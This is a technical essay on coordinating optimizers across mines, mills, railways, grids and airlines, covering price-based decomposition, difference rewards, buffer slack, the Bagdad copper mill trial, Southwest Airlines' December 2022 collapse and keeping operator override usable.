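In the blasting example, the mine's cost is x²/2 and the mill's is 8/x, where x is the blasting effort. If the mill pays the mine p dollars per unit of x, the mine minimizes x²/2 − px by choosing x = p. A payment of $2 per unit therefore leads the mine to choose the joint optimum, x = 2, without knowing anything about grinding.

The mill then pays the mine $4 and spends $4 on grinding, a total of $8, the same as it spent when x was 1. The mine therefore receives the entire saving of $2.50, and the mill has no reason to sign the contract. If the mill pays only for effort above 1, it pays the mine $2 and saves $2 overall, while the mine gains $0.50. The mine still chooses x = 2 because its choice depends on the price per unit, which hasn't changed. A fixed amount can therefore be used to divide the gain without changing the mine's decision.

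A coordinator still has to find the right price, but can do so without seeing either cost curve. At a price of 1, the mine offers x = 1 and the mill wants to buy 2.83. The coordinator raises the price by half the difference, to 1.91. The mine then offers 1.91 and the mill wants 2.04, so the next price is 1.98. If the coordinator instead adjusted the price by one and a half times the difference, the price would jump to 3.74, fall to 0.32 and keep swinging.

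Dual decomposition applies the same method to many subsystems that share a limited resource. If subsystem i has the plan xᵢ, the cost fᵢ(xᵢ) and the resource use aᵢxᵢ, and K units are available, the loop has three steps:

1. The coordinator announces a price λ per unit of the resource.
2. Each subsystem chooses the plan that minimizes its own cost plus the charge, fᵢ(xᵢ) + λaᵢxᵢ.
3. The coordinator adds up the use and changes the price to max(0, λ + s(Σaᵢxᵢ − K)), where s is the step size. The loop then repeats.

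The loop also estimates how much any plan could be improved. At any price, the sum of the minimized costs and charges, minus λK, is a lower bound on the lowest possible total cost. In the blasting example, the equivalent calculation gives a bound of $5.16 at a price of 1 and $6, the true minimum, at a price of 2. When the costs are convex, the best bound normally equals the lowest possible cost.

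Prices can also be part of a permanent contract. Suppose a retailer buys a seasonal product for $6, sells it for $10 and throws away what is left, while the supplier makes it for $2. The retailer gains $4 from each extra sale and loses $6 on each unsold item, so it orders enough to meet demand in 40% of seasons. Together, the two firms gain $8 from each extra sale and lose $2 on each unsold item, so their best joint order would meet demand in 80% of seasons. If the supplier agrees to buy back unsold items for $5, the retailer loses only $1 on each and orders that larger amount. Subramanian and colleagues describe such buy-back contracts, and warn that a contract with only a wholesale price can perform arbitrarily badly.

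### Prices for coal trains

*Distributed optimisation method for multi-resource constrained scheduling in coal supply chains* (Thomas, Singh and colleagues, 2013) applies dual decomposition to a problem based on Australian coal. Several independent mines need trains to deliver their coal before ships arrive, and there are too few trains to give every mine its preferred times. Each type of train has its own price for each hour. Each mine plans its production and requests trains at those prices, and the price rises in any hour when the mines request more trains than exist. A scheduling program then moves the conflicting trips to produce a timetable the railway can run.

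Thomas (2014), in *Approaches to Supply Chain Coordination*, compared this price method with a single integrated model on 240 randomly generated cases with 5 to 15 mines. Both had an hour of computing time. The median gap between the cost of the best plan found and the lower bound, as a percentage of that plan's cost, was 4% for the price method and 41% for the integrated model, counting a case with no plan as 100%. The integrated model found no workable plan in 111 cases. But with only five mines, its plans were on average about 1.5% cheaper than the price method's.

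A second method, column generation, keeps the plans each mine has proposed at various prices and looks for the best combination of one plan per mine.

| Method | Cases with a gap below 5% | Cases with a gap below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated model | 17 of 240 | 24 of 240 |
| Price method | 134 of 240 | 198 of 240 |
| Column generation | 216 of 240 | 232 of 240 |

These results show only that dividing the problem made it solvable within an hour, not that separate planning is better in principle. The gap also exaggerates the integrated model's disadvantage, because a weak lower bound can produce a large gap even when the plan is good. Newer solvers and computers would probably move the point at which the integrated model fails, so an operation should repeat the comparison on its own cases.

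In both methods, the coordinator had access to everyone's information. Thomas also tested versions that kept more of it private. To calculate total cost, for example, one party starts with a secret random number, say 500. The next adds its cost of 120 and passes on 620, another adds 90, and so on. Subtracting 500 at the end gives the total without anyone announcing an individual cost.

*Decentralised decision-making in a multi-party supply chain* (Thomas, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to a port terminal with limited capacity for unloading trains. In the thesis experiments with all three parties, the gap was below 20% in about 75% of cases when the parties shared their costs, in just over 50% when they kept them private, and in 25% for the integrated model. Keeping costs private therefore made the results considerably worse, but they were still better than the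 integrated model's within the time limit.

### Where prices fail

When choices are all-or-nothing, the coordinator may have no price that works. Suppose two mines both want the only train available at noon, and waiting would cost each of them $10,000. If the train's price is below $10,000, both request it, and if the price is above $10,000, neither does, so no price makes exactly one mine want it. Someone still needs the authority to tell one mine to wait, and the scheduling program in the coal studies exists to settle such conflicts.

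Slow convergence is also common. In Thomas's experiments, the price method found good plans quickly, but after the first half hour the gap shrank by only about one percentage point every 15 minutes. Prices in column generation can swing widely between rounds. Thomas reduced the swings by averaging each new price with the best earlier price and penalizing large departures from that earlier price.

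Misreported costs are harder to fix. Suppose the mill in the blasting example knows that its answers affect the price. At a price of 2, it pays $8 in total, including the full payment to the mine. By understating how much blasting it needs, it can lower the price to 1.59 and its total to $7.56. The combined cost of the mine and mill then rises from $6 to $6.30. This still captures 88% of the possible saving, but the loss could be larger elsewhere. Thomas assumes that everyone is truthful and that the rail operator acts as an honest broker, so the experiments don't measure this risk. Audits, or prices based on metered quantities such as rock size, would make misreporting harder.

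### Rewards for agents that learn

The cooperative controllers above have a model, so they can calculate how their actions affect the common objective. An agent that learns by trial and error may see only its reward. If a hundred agents all receive the same total as their reward, each has trouble telling whether its own action or another agent's raised it.

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied rewards that avoid this problem. In the form now known as a difference reward, agent i receives

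Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

where G is the common objective. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises the agent's reward raises G by the same amount. Subtracting it removes much of the variation caused by other agents.

Suppose ten trucks each carry one load an hour to crusher A or crusher B. Crusher A handles rich ore worth $300 a load but can take only five loads an hour. Crusher B can take all ten, at $100 a load. If the trucks at each crusher split its earnings equally, all ten go to A and get $150 each, since a truck that switched to B would get only $100. Together they earn $1,500 an hour. With difference rewards, each truck gets the amount it adds to the total. While more than five trucks are at A, each of them gets nothing, because A would process five loads without it. A truck that switches to B gets $100, so trucks switch until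 five remain at A, where each now adds $300. The total rises to $2,000 an hour.

Wolpert and Tumer reported that rewards of this kind could outperform a shared team reward by orders of magnitude. However, someone must estimate what would have happened without each agent. This is easy for the crushers but difficult for a whole mine without a good simulator.

*Optimas: Optimizing Compound AI Systems with Globally Aligned Local Rewards* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to compound AI systems, which combine parts such as language models, search tools and smaller prediction models. Each component has its own learned reward function, trained so that an output with a higher local reward tends to give a better final result. The method can then improve a prompt in one component and the weights of a model in another without running the full system for every trial. As the components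 change, it updates the reward functions to keep them aligned with the final result. Across five systems, Optimas performed about 12% better on average than the methods it was compared with. Unlike an exact difference reward, a learned one can be wrong, so a designer still has to check it against full runs.

### Teams of language-model agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared architectures for language-model agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and architectures with similar computing budgets. Some teams of agents worked independently and pooled their answers, some discussed the task as equals, and some had a central agent that assigned the work and checked the results.

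On financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, centrally directed teams scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On web research, central direction made almost no difference, while discussion among equals raised scores by about 9%. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Errors spread much more in independent teams than in centrally directed ones.

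This pattern fits the earlier advice to divide a system where the couplings are weak. The experiments provide less evidence about where to draw an objective's boundary, because all the agents on a team worked on the same task. They mainly compare ways of dividing the work and sharing information. A supply chain owned by several firms would add conflicting objectives, which a central agent can't remove just by assigning tasks.

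*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on the beer game, a classroom exercise in which each player manages one stage of a supply chain and orders from the next. The best agents had lower costs than human teams, but this is a weak test of the architecture because people are known to play the game badly. A stronger test would give the same models the same information and change only their objectives or authority.

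### Matching the architecture to the operation

A single optimizer is a good choice when one organization owns all the equipment, the problem is small enough to solve before the deadline, and many decisions are indivisible or subject to shared limits. The five-mine coal cases are an example. Cooperative controllers suit a plant whose units already have good models and fast communication, provided the owner stops judging each unit by its own costs. Prices suit separate firms that share something divisible and measurable, such as power or track capacity.

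Before installing a cooperative scheme, engineers can replay recorded disturbances and plot the common cost after each round. If the cost is still falling steeply when time runs out, the controllers need more rounds or a different division of the plant. If the cost rises, the controllers may be using different models or old plans. In a scheme coordinated by prices, the warning signs are prices that keep alternating between high and low, and a final scheduling step that has to rewrite most of the plans.

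The engineers should also cut the communication links during a test. Rawlings and Stewart suggest a plant's previous decentralized control as a possible backup, but it may be unstable if the plant has changed since those controllers were last used. In the two-unit example, returning to the original separate controllers would make the outputs diverge within a few steps. A safer backup would hold the last inputs or respond much more slowly until the link returns.

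## Deciding how much slack to keep

Any of these architectures will tend to cut slack if the objective includes the cost of a buffer but the model omits the events the buffer protects against. An ore stockpile ties up money and machinery every day but earns a return only when the ore supply stops. If the model leaves out crusher breakdowns, the optimizer will minimize cost by keeping no stockpile.

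An end-to-end optimizer usually finds more slack to cut than local controllers would. Under local control, the mine, the mill and the railway each hold stock partly because they don't know what the others are about to do. An optimizer that has everyone's plans can predict much of this, so some of the stock becomes unnecessary, and removing it is a real gain from a wider boundary. But the optimizer also controls every buffer, so one wrong assumption can lead it to shrink all of them at once.

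Suppose keeping some extra ore costs $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, and prevents a $1 million loss whenever the crusher has a long breakdown. The ore is worth keeping if such breakdowns happen more often than about once every five and a half years. If they happen at random, once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that three years of records contain none. An optimizer fitted to records with no long breakdowns would remove the extra ore, even though keeping it saves money on average.

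### The Bagdad copper mill

In 2018 the mining company Freeport-McMoRan ran down a buffer of this kind at its Bagdad mine in Arizona. *Inside a mining company's AI transformation* gives the fullest account, but it was published by McKinsey, a consultancy that helped build the model and has an interest in its success. Freeport had planned to spend $200 million expanding the mill to raise production by 20%. Then the price of copper fell from about $3.30 to $2.75 a pound in roughly a month, and the company looked for ways to get more copper from its existing equipment.

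The mill's staff had been using a single set of upper and lower limits for 42 control settings. A team of Bagdad employees and McKinsey data scientists trained a machine-learning model on three years of operating data and found that the mine was sending the mill seven types of ore, which needed different settings. They built a program called TROI, which searched for the settings that would produce the most copper from the current ore. It issued recommendations every 12 hours, and metallurgists chose which ones to follow. The team also changed the mill's objective from meeting production and cost targets to producing as much copper as possible at a reasonable cost.

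The analysis had suggested a gain of 10% or more, but by mid-October the team was still far short of that. Nobody was eager to try one recommendation, to feed the mill faster. The operators had long kept the stockpile in front of the mill above a minimum size because they thought a small pile would hurt the mill's performance. The model contained no such minimum, and nobody at the site knew whether keeping one helped.

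The general manager, Justin Cross, asked the mine to run at full speed and promised not to blame anyone for extra spending or breakdowns. Everything was open to experiment except worker safety and equipment integrity. The mine used more explosives and kept the crusher as full as it could. Trucks queued to feed it, despite a long-standing directive against idle trucks. On October 19 the team sped up the mill, and copper production immediately rose by 5%. The stockpile fell below the old minimum, but new ore arrived fast enough to keep the mill going, and the faster pace held for weeks.

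In the last quarter of 2018, the mill processed more than 85,000 tonnes of ore a day, 10% more than in the previous quarter. The share of copper it recovered from the ore rose by one percentage point. McKinsey expected an extra 20 million pounds of copper a year and reported that Freeport could avoid most of the $200 million expansion. McKinsey Quarterly's later article *Freeport-McMoRan turns data into value* puts the saving at half the planned capital.

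International Mining, a trade magazine, lists the whole site's copper output in millions of pounds:

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49 | 48 | 45 | 57 |
| 2019 | 55 | 57 | 58 | 48 |

Output rose by 27% in the quarter of the trial. The extra throughput and recovery can't explain all of that rise, so richer ore or the site's separate leaching plant probably contributed. The magazine gives no reason for the drop a year later, which may also have had little to do with the mill. The expected gain of 20 million pounds a year is 5 million a quarter, so swings of this size could easily hide it. Freeport was convinced enough to extend the program to its other mines in the Americas, where it expected about 200 million extra pounds in 2022.

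The trial also moved slack into the queue of waiting trucks, which acts as a buffer because the crusher always has a load ready. The old directive had kept the trucks busy but may have led to a larger stockpile further along. By letting some trucks wait, the mine could supply the mill steadily with less ore on the ground. An optimizer that covered only the trucks would have treated the queue as waste.

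### What a few good months can rule out

The weeks after October 19 are good evidence that the mill could grind faster with a smaller pile on ordinary days, but poor evidence about rare disruptions. If a stoppage long enough to empty the smaller pile happens once every five years on average, 95% of quarters will pass without one. With 95% confidence, a quarter without such a stoppage rules out only rates above about one a month, and three years without one would rule out only rates above about one a year.

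The model's training data also probably contained few hours with a small pile, because the operators had kept the pile above its minimum for years. At the faster feed rate of 85,000 tonnes a day, a pile of 20,000 tonnes would last 5.6 hours, down from 6.2 hours at the old rate.

Trying the smaller pile was still reasonable. Executives knew the whole operation might stop for hours and accepted that risk, and the crew could slow the mill and rebuild the pile if the experiment went badly. But before making the change permanent, a mine should replay its full record of crusher stoppages against the smaller pile. That would be a harder test than several more months of normal running.

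### Waiting times near full capacity

The busier a machine is, the less time it has to absorb irregularities, and waits grow more than proportionally. Let ρ be the share of the time that a crusher is busy. In the simplest queueing model, trucks arrive at random and unloading times vary at random, with short ones more common than long ones. An arriving truck finds ρ/(1 − ρ) trucks at the crusher on average, and waits one average unloading time, or "service time", for each of them.

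| Crusher's use | Average wait, in service times | Wait if unloading takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes |

Raising utilization from 80% to 95% increases output by 19% and makes the average wait almost five times as long. This may be worthwhile if trucks are cheap and crushers are expensive, but the optimizer can weigh output against waiting only if its objective includes both.

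The same expression gives the time to recover from a stoppage. If the crusher stops for an hour, ρ hours of work build up. Once it restarts, a fraction 1 − ρ of each hour is free for the backlog, so clearing it takes ρ/(1 − ρ) hours. That is 4 hours at 80% use and 19 hours at 95%, when another stoppage may well begin before the backlog is cleared.

Joint scheduling can make high utilization safer by spacing the trucks more evenly. By a standard approximation, halving the relative variation in both arrival and unloading times cuts the average wait to a quarter. The crusher could then run at 94% utilization with the same average wait it had at 80%, four service times. But if bad weather or a failed radio link brings the old variation back, the average wait at 94% rises to about 16 service times.

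### Safety stock and pooling

Safety stock is the extra stock a business holds in case demand is higher than expected. Suppose a warehouse sells an average of 1,000 units before its next delivery, with a standard deviation of 100, and demand is normally distributed. A safety stock of 1.64 standard deviations, or 164 units, is then enough in 95% of cases.

If the true standard deviation is 200, twice the model's estimate, the same 164 units equal only 0.82 standard deviations and are enough in 79% of cases. Shortages become about four times as frequent and larger, so the average shortfall per delivery rises about elevenfold, from about 2 units to 23.

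Better information can reduce the slack an operator needs, because a buffer only has to cover what the operator can't predict. Freeport-McMoRan now has sensors on equipment from shovel buckets to processing circuits, and its *America at 250* reports that the data help staff respond faster to changes in the ore.

Sharing one buffer between several users can also save stock. If four warehouses each hold 164 extra units, they hold 656 in total. If they share one stock and their demands are independent, high demand at one will often coincide with low demand at another. Because the variances add, the standard deviation of total demand is √4 × 100 = 200, so 1.64 × 200 = 328 extra units are enough, half of what the warehouses need when they hold stock separately.

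The saving shrinks as the demands become more correlated, and disappears when they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation between each pair of warehouses is r, the standard deviation of the total is 100 × √(4 + 12r).

| Correlation between warehouses | Shared stock that covers 95% of cases | Cases covered by a shared stock of 328 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 434 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 519 | 85% |
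| 1 | 656 | 79% |

With full correlation, pooling saves nothing, and a company that has already halved its stock is back at 79%. Treating four fully correlated shocks as independent has the same effect as halving the true standard deviation, and the mistake is easy to make with data from ordinary days, when the warehouses do vary separately. In Texas in February 2021, the same cold hit both gas wells and power stations, and neighbors that might otherwise have helped each other were short at the same time.

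### Highly optimized tolerance

A designer can include disruptions in the model and still produce a brittle system. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, demonstrate this with a simplified forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where each cell is empty or holds one tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if the cell holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of cells that still have trees after an average fire.

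If the trees stand at random, the yield peaks when about 59% of the cells are full. Beyond that, the trees link up across the grid and one spark can burn most of them. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each in the cell where it raised the expected yield the most, and reached a yield of over 90%. The remaining empty cells formed firebreaks around small groups of trees where sparks were most likely and large groups where sparks were rare.

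The planned forest withstands the sparks it was designed for, but it has two weaknesses that a random forest lacks. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and a change in where the sparks fall can be disastrous. When sparks fall evenly over a forest planned for a bell-shaped pattern, large fires become more frequent than small ones.

A row of 240 trees illustrates the second weakness. The owner can build 15 firebreaks, which divide the row into 16 blocks, and each spark burns one block. Sparks land in the left half 90% of the time. The best plan puts 12 blocks of 10 trees on the left and 4 blocks of 30 on the right, with an average loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees. With equal blocks, the average loss would be 15 trees.

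| Share of sparks in the left half | Average loss, optimized blocks | Average loss, equal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 15 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 |
| 10% | 28 | 15 |

The optimized plan saves three trees per fire when the forecast is right but loses five more trees per fire if the sparks spread out evenly.

Carlson and Doyle also found that the sizes of fires in their planned forests follow a power law. This means that fires become steadily rarer as their size grows, but slowly enough that very large ones still matter. *Re-inventing Willis* disputes how much this explains, showing that in the generalized version of the model, the power law for losses follows from other power laws that Carlson and Doyle assume at the start. The objection weakens their account of why such patterns are so common in nature and engineering, but it doesn't affect the brittleness, since the row of trees is brittle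 without any power law. Carlson and Doyle treat the power law as the least important feature of these systems, and they stress that the forest isn't a realistic model of anything in particular.

A more practical reply is that the brittleness comes partly from the objective. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* repeats the forest calculation for a risk-averse engineer, who accepts a lower average yield to have fewer very large losses. Disasters then become rare, even if the forecast and the construction are perfect. Equal blocks in the row of trees are such a choice, since they lose three more trees per fire on average but halve the largest possible fire, from 30 trees to 15. Carlson and Doyle mention a similar remedy, to "back off from the peak yield". An optimizer told to maximize the average will not do this unless someone adds the risk to its objective or its constraints.

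### Do efficient grids drift toward large blackouts?

Power companies add capacity over decades, and their customers use it up. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues argue in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007) that this cycle keeps a grid close to the point where large blackouts become likely.

When a power line fails, its power flows onto other lines, and some of these may fail too, causing a cascade. If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ). That is 2 failures at λ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. Near λ = 1, the critical point, cascades of every size occur, up to the whole grid. Heavier loading raises λ because each line has less spare capacity to take on power from failed lines.

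A slower process sets the loading. While a grid has large margins, blackouts are rare, so carrying more power over the same lines is profitable. Demand also grows, and the margins shrink. Once blackouts become frequent, engineers upgrade the parts that failed, and the margins recover. When Dobson and colleagues simulated a grid under these pressures, it settled near its critical point. In such a system, an upgrade that at first prevents small blackouts can later lead to more large ones, for example if operators use the new capacity to carry more power.

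Blackout records fit the idea. Dobson and colleagues plotted North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found something close to a power law. Published exponents range from −1.3 to −2 for North America and from −1.6 to −1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. With an exponent of −2, blackouts of 1,000 to 2,000 MW are a tenth as frequent as those of 100 to 200 MW but ten times as large, so both sizes cause about the same total damage. With an exponent of −1.6, the larger blackouts cause about two and a half times as much damage as the smaller ones. Planning only for the smaller, more common blackouts would therefore miss at least half of the combined damage.

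But a power law in blackout records doesn't prove that the grid drifted to a critical point. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer a simpler explanation, that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. When line failures split a grid into islands, the largest city in an island that is short of power accounts for most of the people affected. In US data, the tails of the city-size and blackout-size distributions have similar exponents. Nesti and colleagues also simulated the German grid and found that even under heavy loading, about 90% of blackouts involved a single disconnection, not a long chain of small failures. However, their model had fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the power law.

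The two explanations support different remedies. In Nesti and colleagues' formula, reducing the load on the lines from 90% to 70% of their emergency limits makes very large blackouts only about 29% rarer, if the pattern of failures stays the same. Nesti and colleagues therefore doubt that upgrading the network is the best use of money, and suggest local generation and storage that can supply customers throughout a blackout of a given length. In Dobson and colleagues' model, the margins matter more, as does whether someone protects them after an upgrade.

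The evidence for the drift comes mainly from a simulation that has the economic pressure and the upgrades built in. It shows that the two together could produce the observed pattern, but other causes could too. The narrower claim that a heavily loaded grid has less room to absorb a failure doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Airlines also decide how much slack to keep every time they write a timetable. *Anatomy of a Crash* (2014) explains that they shorten the gaps between arrivals and departures so that each aircraft can fly more, and that a network near its limits absorbs disruptions less well. The official findings on the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule at the end of 2022 support a more complicated explanation than a lack of slack.

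Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between December 21 and January 2, affecting over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). The department imposed a $140 million penalty for late refunds, poor notice of cancellations and inadequate customer service. It had also been investigating whether Southwest scheduled flights unrealistically, but closed that inquiry as part of the settlement without making a finding.

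Southwest's disruption began with Winter Storm Elliott. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023), the testimony of the airline's chief operating officer to the US Senate, describes how it spread. Southwest cancelled almost every flight at Denver from the evening of December 21 to the morning of December 23, and at Chicago Midway from midday on December 22 to the end of December 23. A quarter of its crews start work at these two stations, its largest. Crews generally fly three-day sequences across the country, so when a crew can't take its first flight, later flights elsewhere are left uncovered. Southwest used reserve crews from its other nine bases, but by December 24 the disruption had become a problem with crews rather than weather.

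Reserve crews are a pooled buffer, and here the shocks were correlated. Two bases closed at the same time, and then the storm moved east to more airports. Aircraft also ran short in places with no severe weather. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (2025) uses public flight times to estimate where Southwest's aircraft were during the first four days. It finds the usual distribution of aircraft on the first morning, then a growing shortage at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix. Nearly half of the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix pass through Denver or Midway. Southwest doesn't publish the positions of its aircraft, so these are inferences from only a few days of disrupted flights.

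The scarcest resource was the crew schedulers' time. Cancellations close to departure came in faster than schedulers could reassign the crews, so ρ was above 1, and such a backlog grows until arrivals slow down. The backlog also left the software without the up-to-date crew locations it needed to assign crews correctly. Southwest recovered by cancelling about two-thirds of its flights from December 27 to 29, which created enough slack to put crews and aircraft back in position. It returned to a normal schedule on December 30.

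Southwest had pilots to spare, but nobody could match them to aircraft in time. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the pilots' union's testimony at the same hearing, Murray (2023) reports that 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day were traveling as passengers and that Southwest flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them. One program planned how to recover aircraft and passenger routes with little regard for crews, and the separate program that planned the crews could contradict it. Other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble.

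Narrow objective boundaries therefore made the collapse worse, and wider ones could have helped. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) argues for planning the recovery of aircraft, crews, maintenance and airport capacity together, because planning them one at a time ignores how they depend on one another. An optimizer that tightens the normal timetable uses up slack, while one that replans after a storm makes better use of the slack that remains. A company could sensibly install the replanning optimizer and still restrict the one that tightens the timetable.

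Southwest's tight timetable probably helped the disruption spread, but the official record doesn't establish it as a cause. Murray had warned in November 2022 that the airline was "one thunderstorm, one air traffic control event, one IT router failure away" from a meltdown. The union blamed poor preparation and old crew systems more than the timetable, though it had also warned in 2021 that the network had no margin for error. Watterson defended the schedule, saying the airline had more employees per aircraft than ever before and had flown about as much in January with high reliability. Several snowstorms at Denver tested the schedule that month, but not against two large bases closing together. Southwest's own review (Southwest Airlines, 2023) blamed too little winter equipment, waves of cancellations that forced staff to work by hand, and poor communication between teams.

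Southwest added more slack afterwards, including de-icing trucks, 200 engine covers and a group of employees trained to help the crew schedulers in an emergency, and it improved its recovery software. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the fine because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations control center. Among the ten largest US carriers, the airline rose from sixth for punctuality and eighth for completed flights in 2022 to third in both for the first nine months of 2025. The department credits the investment, but Southwest had spent over $1 billion on operations in total, and these rankings mostly measure ordinary days. The union estimated that the collapse cost $820 million. By that estimate, the control center spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one more such collapse by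 14 percentage points.

### Making the reserve a constraint

The simplest way to stop an optimizer from using up a reserve is to make the reserve a constraint. Grid operators do this with the N-1 criterion, so that the grid can survive any single major failure. Suppose three identical lines share their load equally and can carry 500 MW each. An optimizer that only minimizes cost may send 1,500 MW through them. Under N-1, any two lines must be able to carry the full load, so the limit is 1,000 MW, however cheap the extra power is.

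For generators, the rule means keeping enough spare capacity running to replace the largest one. Operators use this reserve when a failure happens, then rebuild it so that the grid can withstand the next failure. The plan must include this reserve, but the people handling an emergency must be free to use it.

A penalty in the objective gives weaker protection than a constraint. If a missing megawatt-hour of reserve costs the optimizer $100, it will sell the reserve whenever the profit exceeds $100, which tends to happen when power is scarce and the reserve matters most. But a constraint requires someone to choose the right amount without seeing it traded off against cost. Solvers help by reporting how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. There is little reason to argue about a minimum stockpile that costs $50 a day, but the reason for one that costs $50,000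 a day needs checking.

N-1 covers only one failure at a time. With ten of the same lines, the rule allows 4,500 MW out of 5,000, so the slack falls from a third of capacity to a tenth. But ten lines contain 45 pairs that could fail together, compared with 3 among three lines. Dobson and colleagues note that planners generally study the first few likely failures and not the spread of many unlikely ones. The Iberian grid met the N-1 criterion on the morning of its blackout.

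### Stress scenarios and a named owner

Stress scenarios can cover some of what a simple rule leaves out. The reviewer keeps the optimizer's plan fixed, adds a disruption, and makes the disruption worse until the plan fails. For a mill that grinds 85,000 tonnes a day, a 12-hour crusher stoppage uses 42,500 tonnes of stockpile. If the pile holds 30,000 tonnes, the plan fails after about eight and a half hours, and managers can decide whether to accept that. For an airline, the scenario might close its two largest crew bases at the same time. The reviewer should also double the model's standard deviations and set the correlations between shared buffers to 1, because both are often set too low and the tests are quick.

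The scenarios should include the people who do the recovery work. A simulation in which schedulers can reassign any number of crews would have missed Southwest's bottleneck. Murray asked for full-scale simulations and exercises that involve frontline employees. The model in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* can generate disrupted days for testing a new timetable. The optimizer should also include serious scenarios, with a limit on how bad the result may be in each. If they only count toward an average, a rare disaster will hardly affect the plan.

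Each buffer also needs a named owner who can explain which disruption it covers, how its size was calculated and who may draw on it. Nobody at Bagdad could do this for the minimum stockpile, so the staff couldn't tell whether the model had found waste or a real risk. An owner could have approved a trial and would have been responsible for deciding when to stop it. The owner's bonus should not depend on reducing stock. After the collapse, Southwest put its network planning team under the same senior leader as the team that runs the network each day, so the person who gains from a tighter timetable now also has to deal with the delays. Slack also makes it easier for a person on the spot to refuse an optimizer's instruction.

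Owners can watch for shrinking slack before a disaster. A reserve that staff use on ordinary days has become part of normal production and won't be available in an emergency. A stockpile's lowest level each week is more informative than its average. Small disruptions are also useful evidence. The pilots' union at Southwest counted nearly a dozen smaller breakdowns over 15 years, which grew more frequent and larger. In the simple queue, if a one-hour stoppage took four hours to clear last year and takes nine now, use of the bottleneck has risen from 80% to 90%. A further rise to 95% would add another ten hours to the clearing time.

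## Keeping local override usable

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions automatic pricing tools that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each. The penny listings cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A shop assistant would have noticed either price at once. Such errors are a good reason to let a person on site override an optimizer, but a wider objective boundary can make an override harder to use even if nobody removes it.

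### Four forms of override

A mill operator can override an optimizer in four ways. A veto rejects a single instruction before it takes effect. Changing a setpoint replaces one of the optimizer's numbers, such as the feed rate, but leaves it running. In manual mode, the operator runs the whole mill until they return control to the optimizer. A shutdown stops the equipment, ideally through separate hardware that works whatever the optimizer is doing.

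Operators can use a veto well only if they can judge the instruction they are vetoing. When the objective covers only the mill, the reason for slowing down is usually in the mill, where the operator can check it. With an end-to-end optimizer, the reason may be a late train or a full port. The operator sees a healthy mill and plenty of ore, and the instruction to slow down could just as well come from a faulty sensor. After a few mistaken vetoes, many people would stop vetoing. The display can help by showing the limit behind each instruction, such as a port stockpile that will be full until 6 p.m., and estimating the loss from ignoring it.

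An operator's change to a setpoint can fail because the optimizer plans around it. Suppose a substation operator hears an unusual noise from a transformer and tries to reduce its load by cutting 50 MW from a power station that sends all its output through that transformer. Demand hasn't changed, so the optimizer makes up the 50 MW from the next cheapest plant. If 80% of that plant's power flows through the same transformer, the transformer's load falls by only 10 MW. A local controller with authority over only the first power station could not have undone the change this way. A better override would let the operator lower the transformer's limit in the optimizer's model, so that every new plan would have to stay within it.

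Manual mode and shutdown avoid this problem, but they can disrupt other subsystems. If a mill has large stockpiles before and after it, stopping it loses little more than the mill's own production. In a tightly scheduled chain, stopping it also idles trucks, trains and perhaps a ship. An operator may stop the mill too readily if their department bears none of these losses, or wait too long if they expect to be blamed for all of them.

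### The ironies of automation

Manual mode also requires someone who can still run the mill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation tends to weaken this skill. Designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't automate. One is watching for failures, although after about half an hour people can't effectively monitor a display on which little happens. Another is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation, even though the operator gets less practice than before automation.

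Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. A new system's first operators can also make it seem safer than it is, because they learned the process by running it manually and their successors will not have.

A wider objective makes local override harder to use. An operator who takes a mill back from an end-to-end optimizer has to do what a local controller would have done and also coordinate with the pit and the railway. The staff there may no longer make the daily phone calls they once used to coordinate with the mill.

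### What the right to veto is worth

Suppose an optimizer sends a mill one plan per shift. The plan is badly wrong in 2% of shifts, and following a bad plan costs $100,000. The operator catches 70% of the bad plans but also vetoes 5% of the good ones. Stockpiles separate the mill from its neighbors, so a wrong veto costs only $5,000.

Correct vetoes save 0.02 × 0.70 × $100,000 = $1,400 per shift, and wrong vetoes cost 0.98 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $245. The right to veto is therefore worth about $1,160 per shift.

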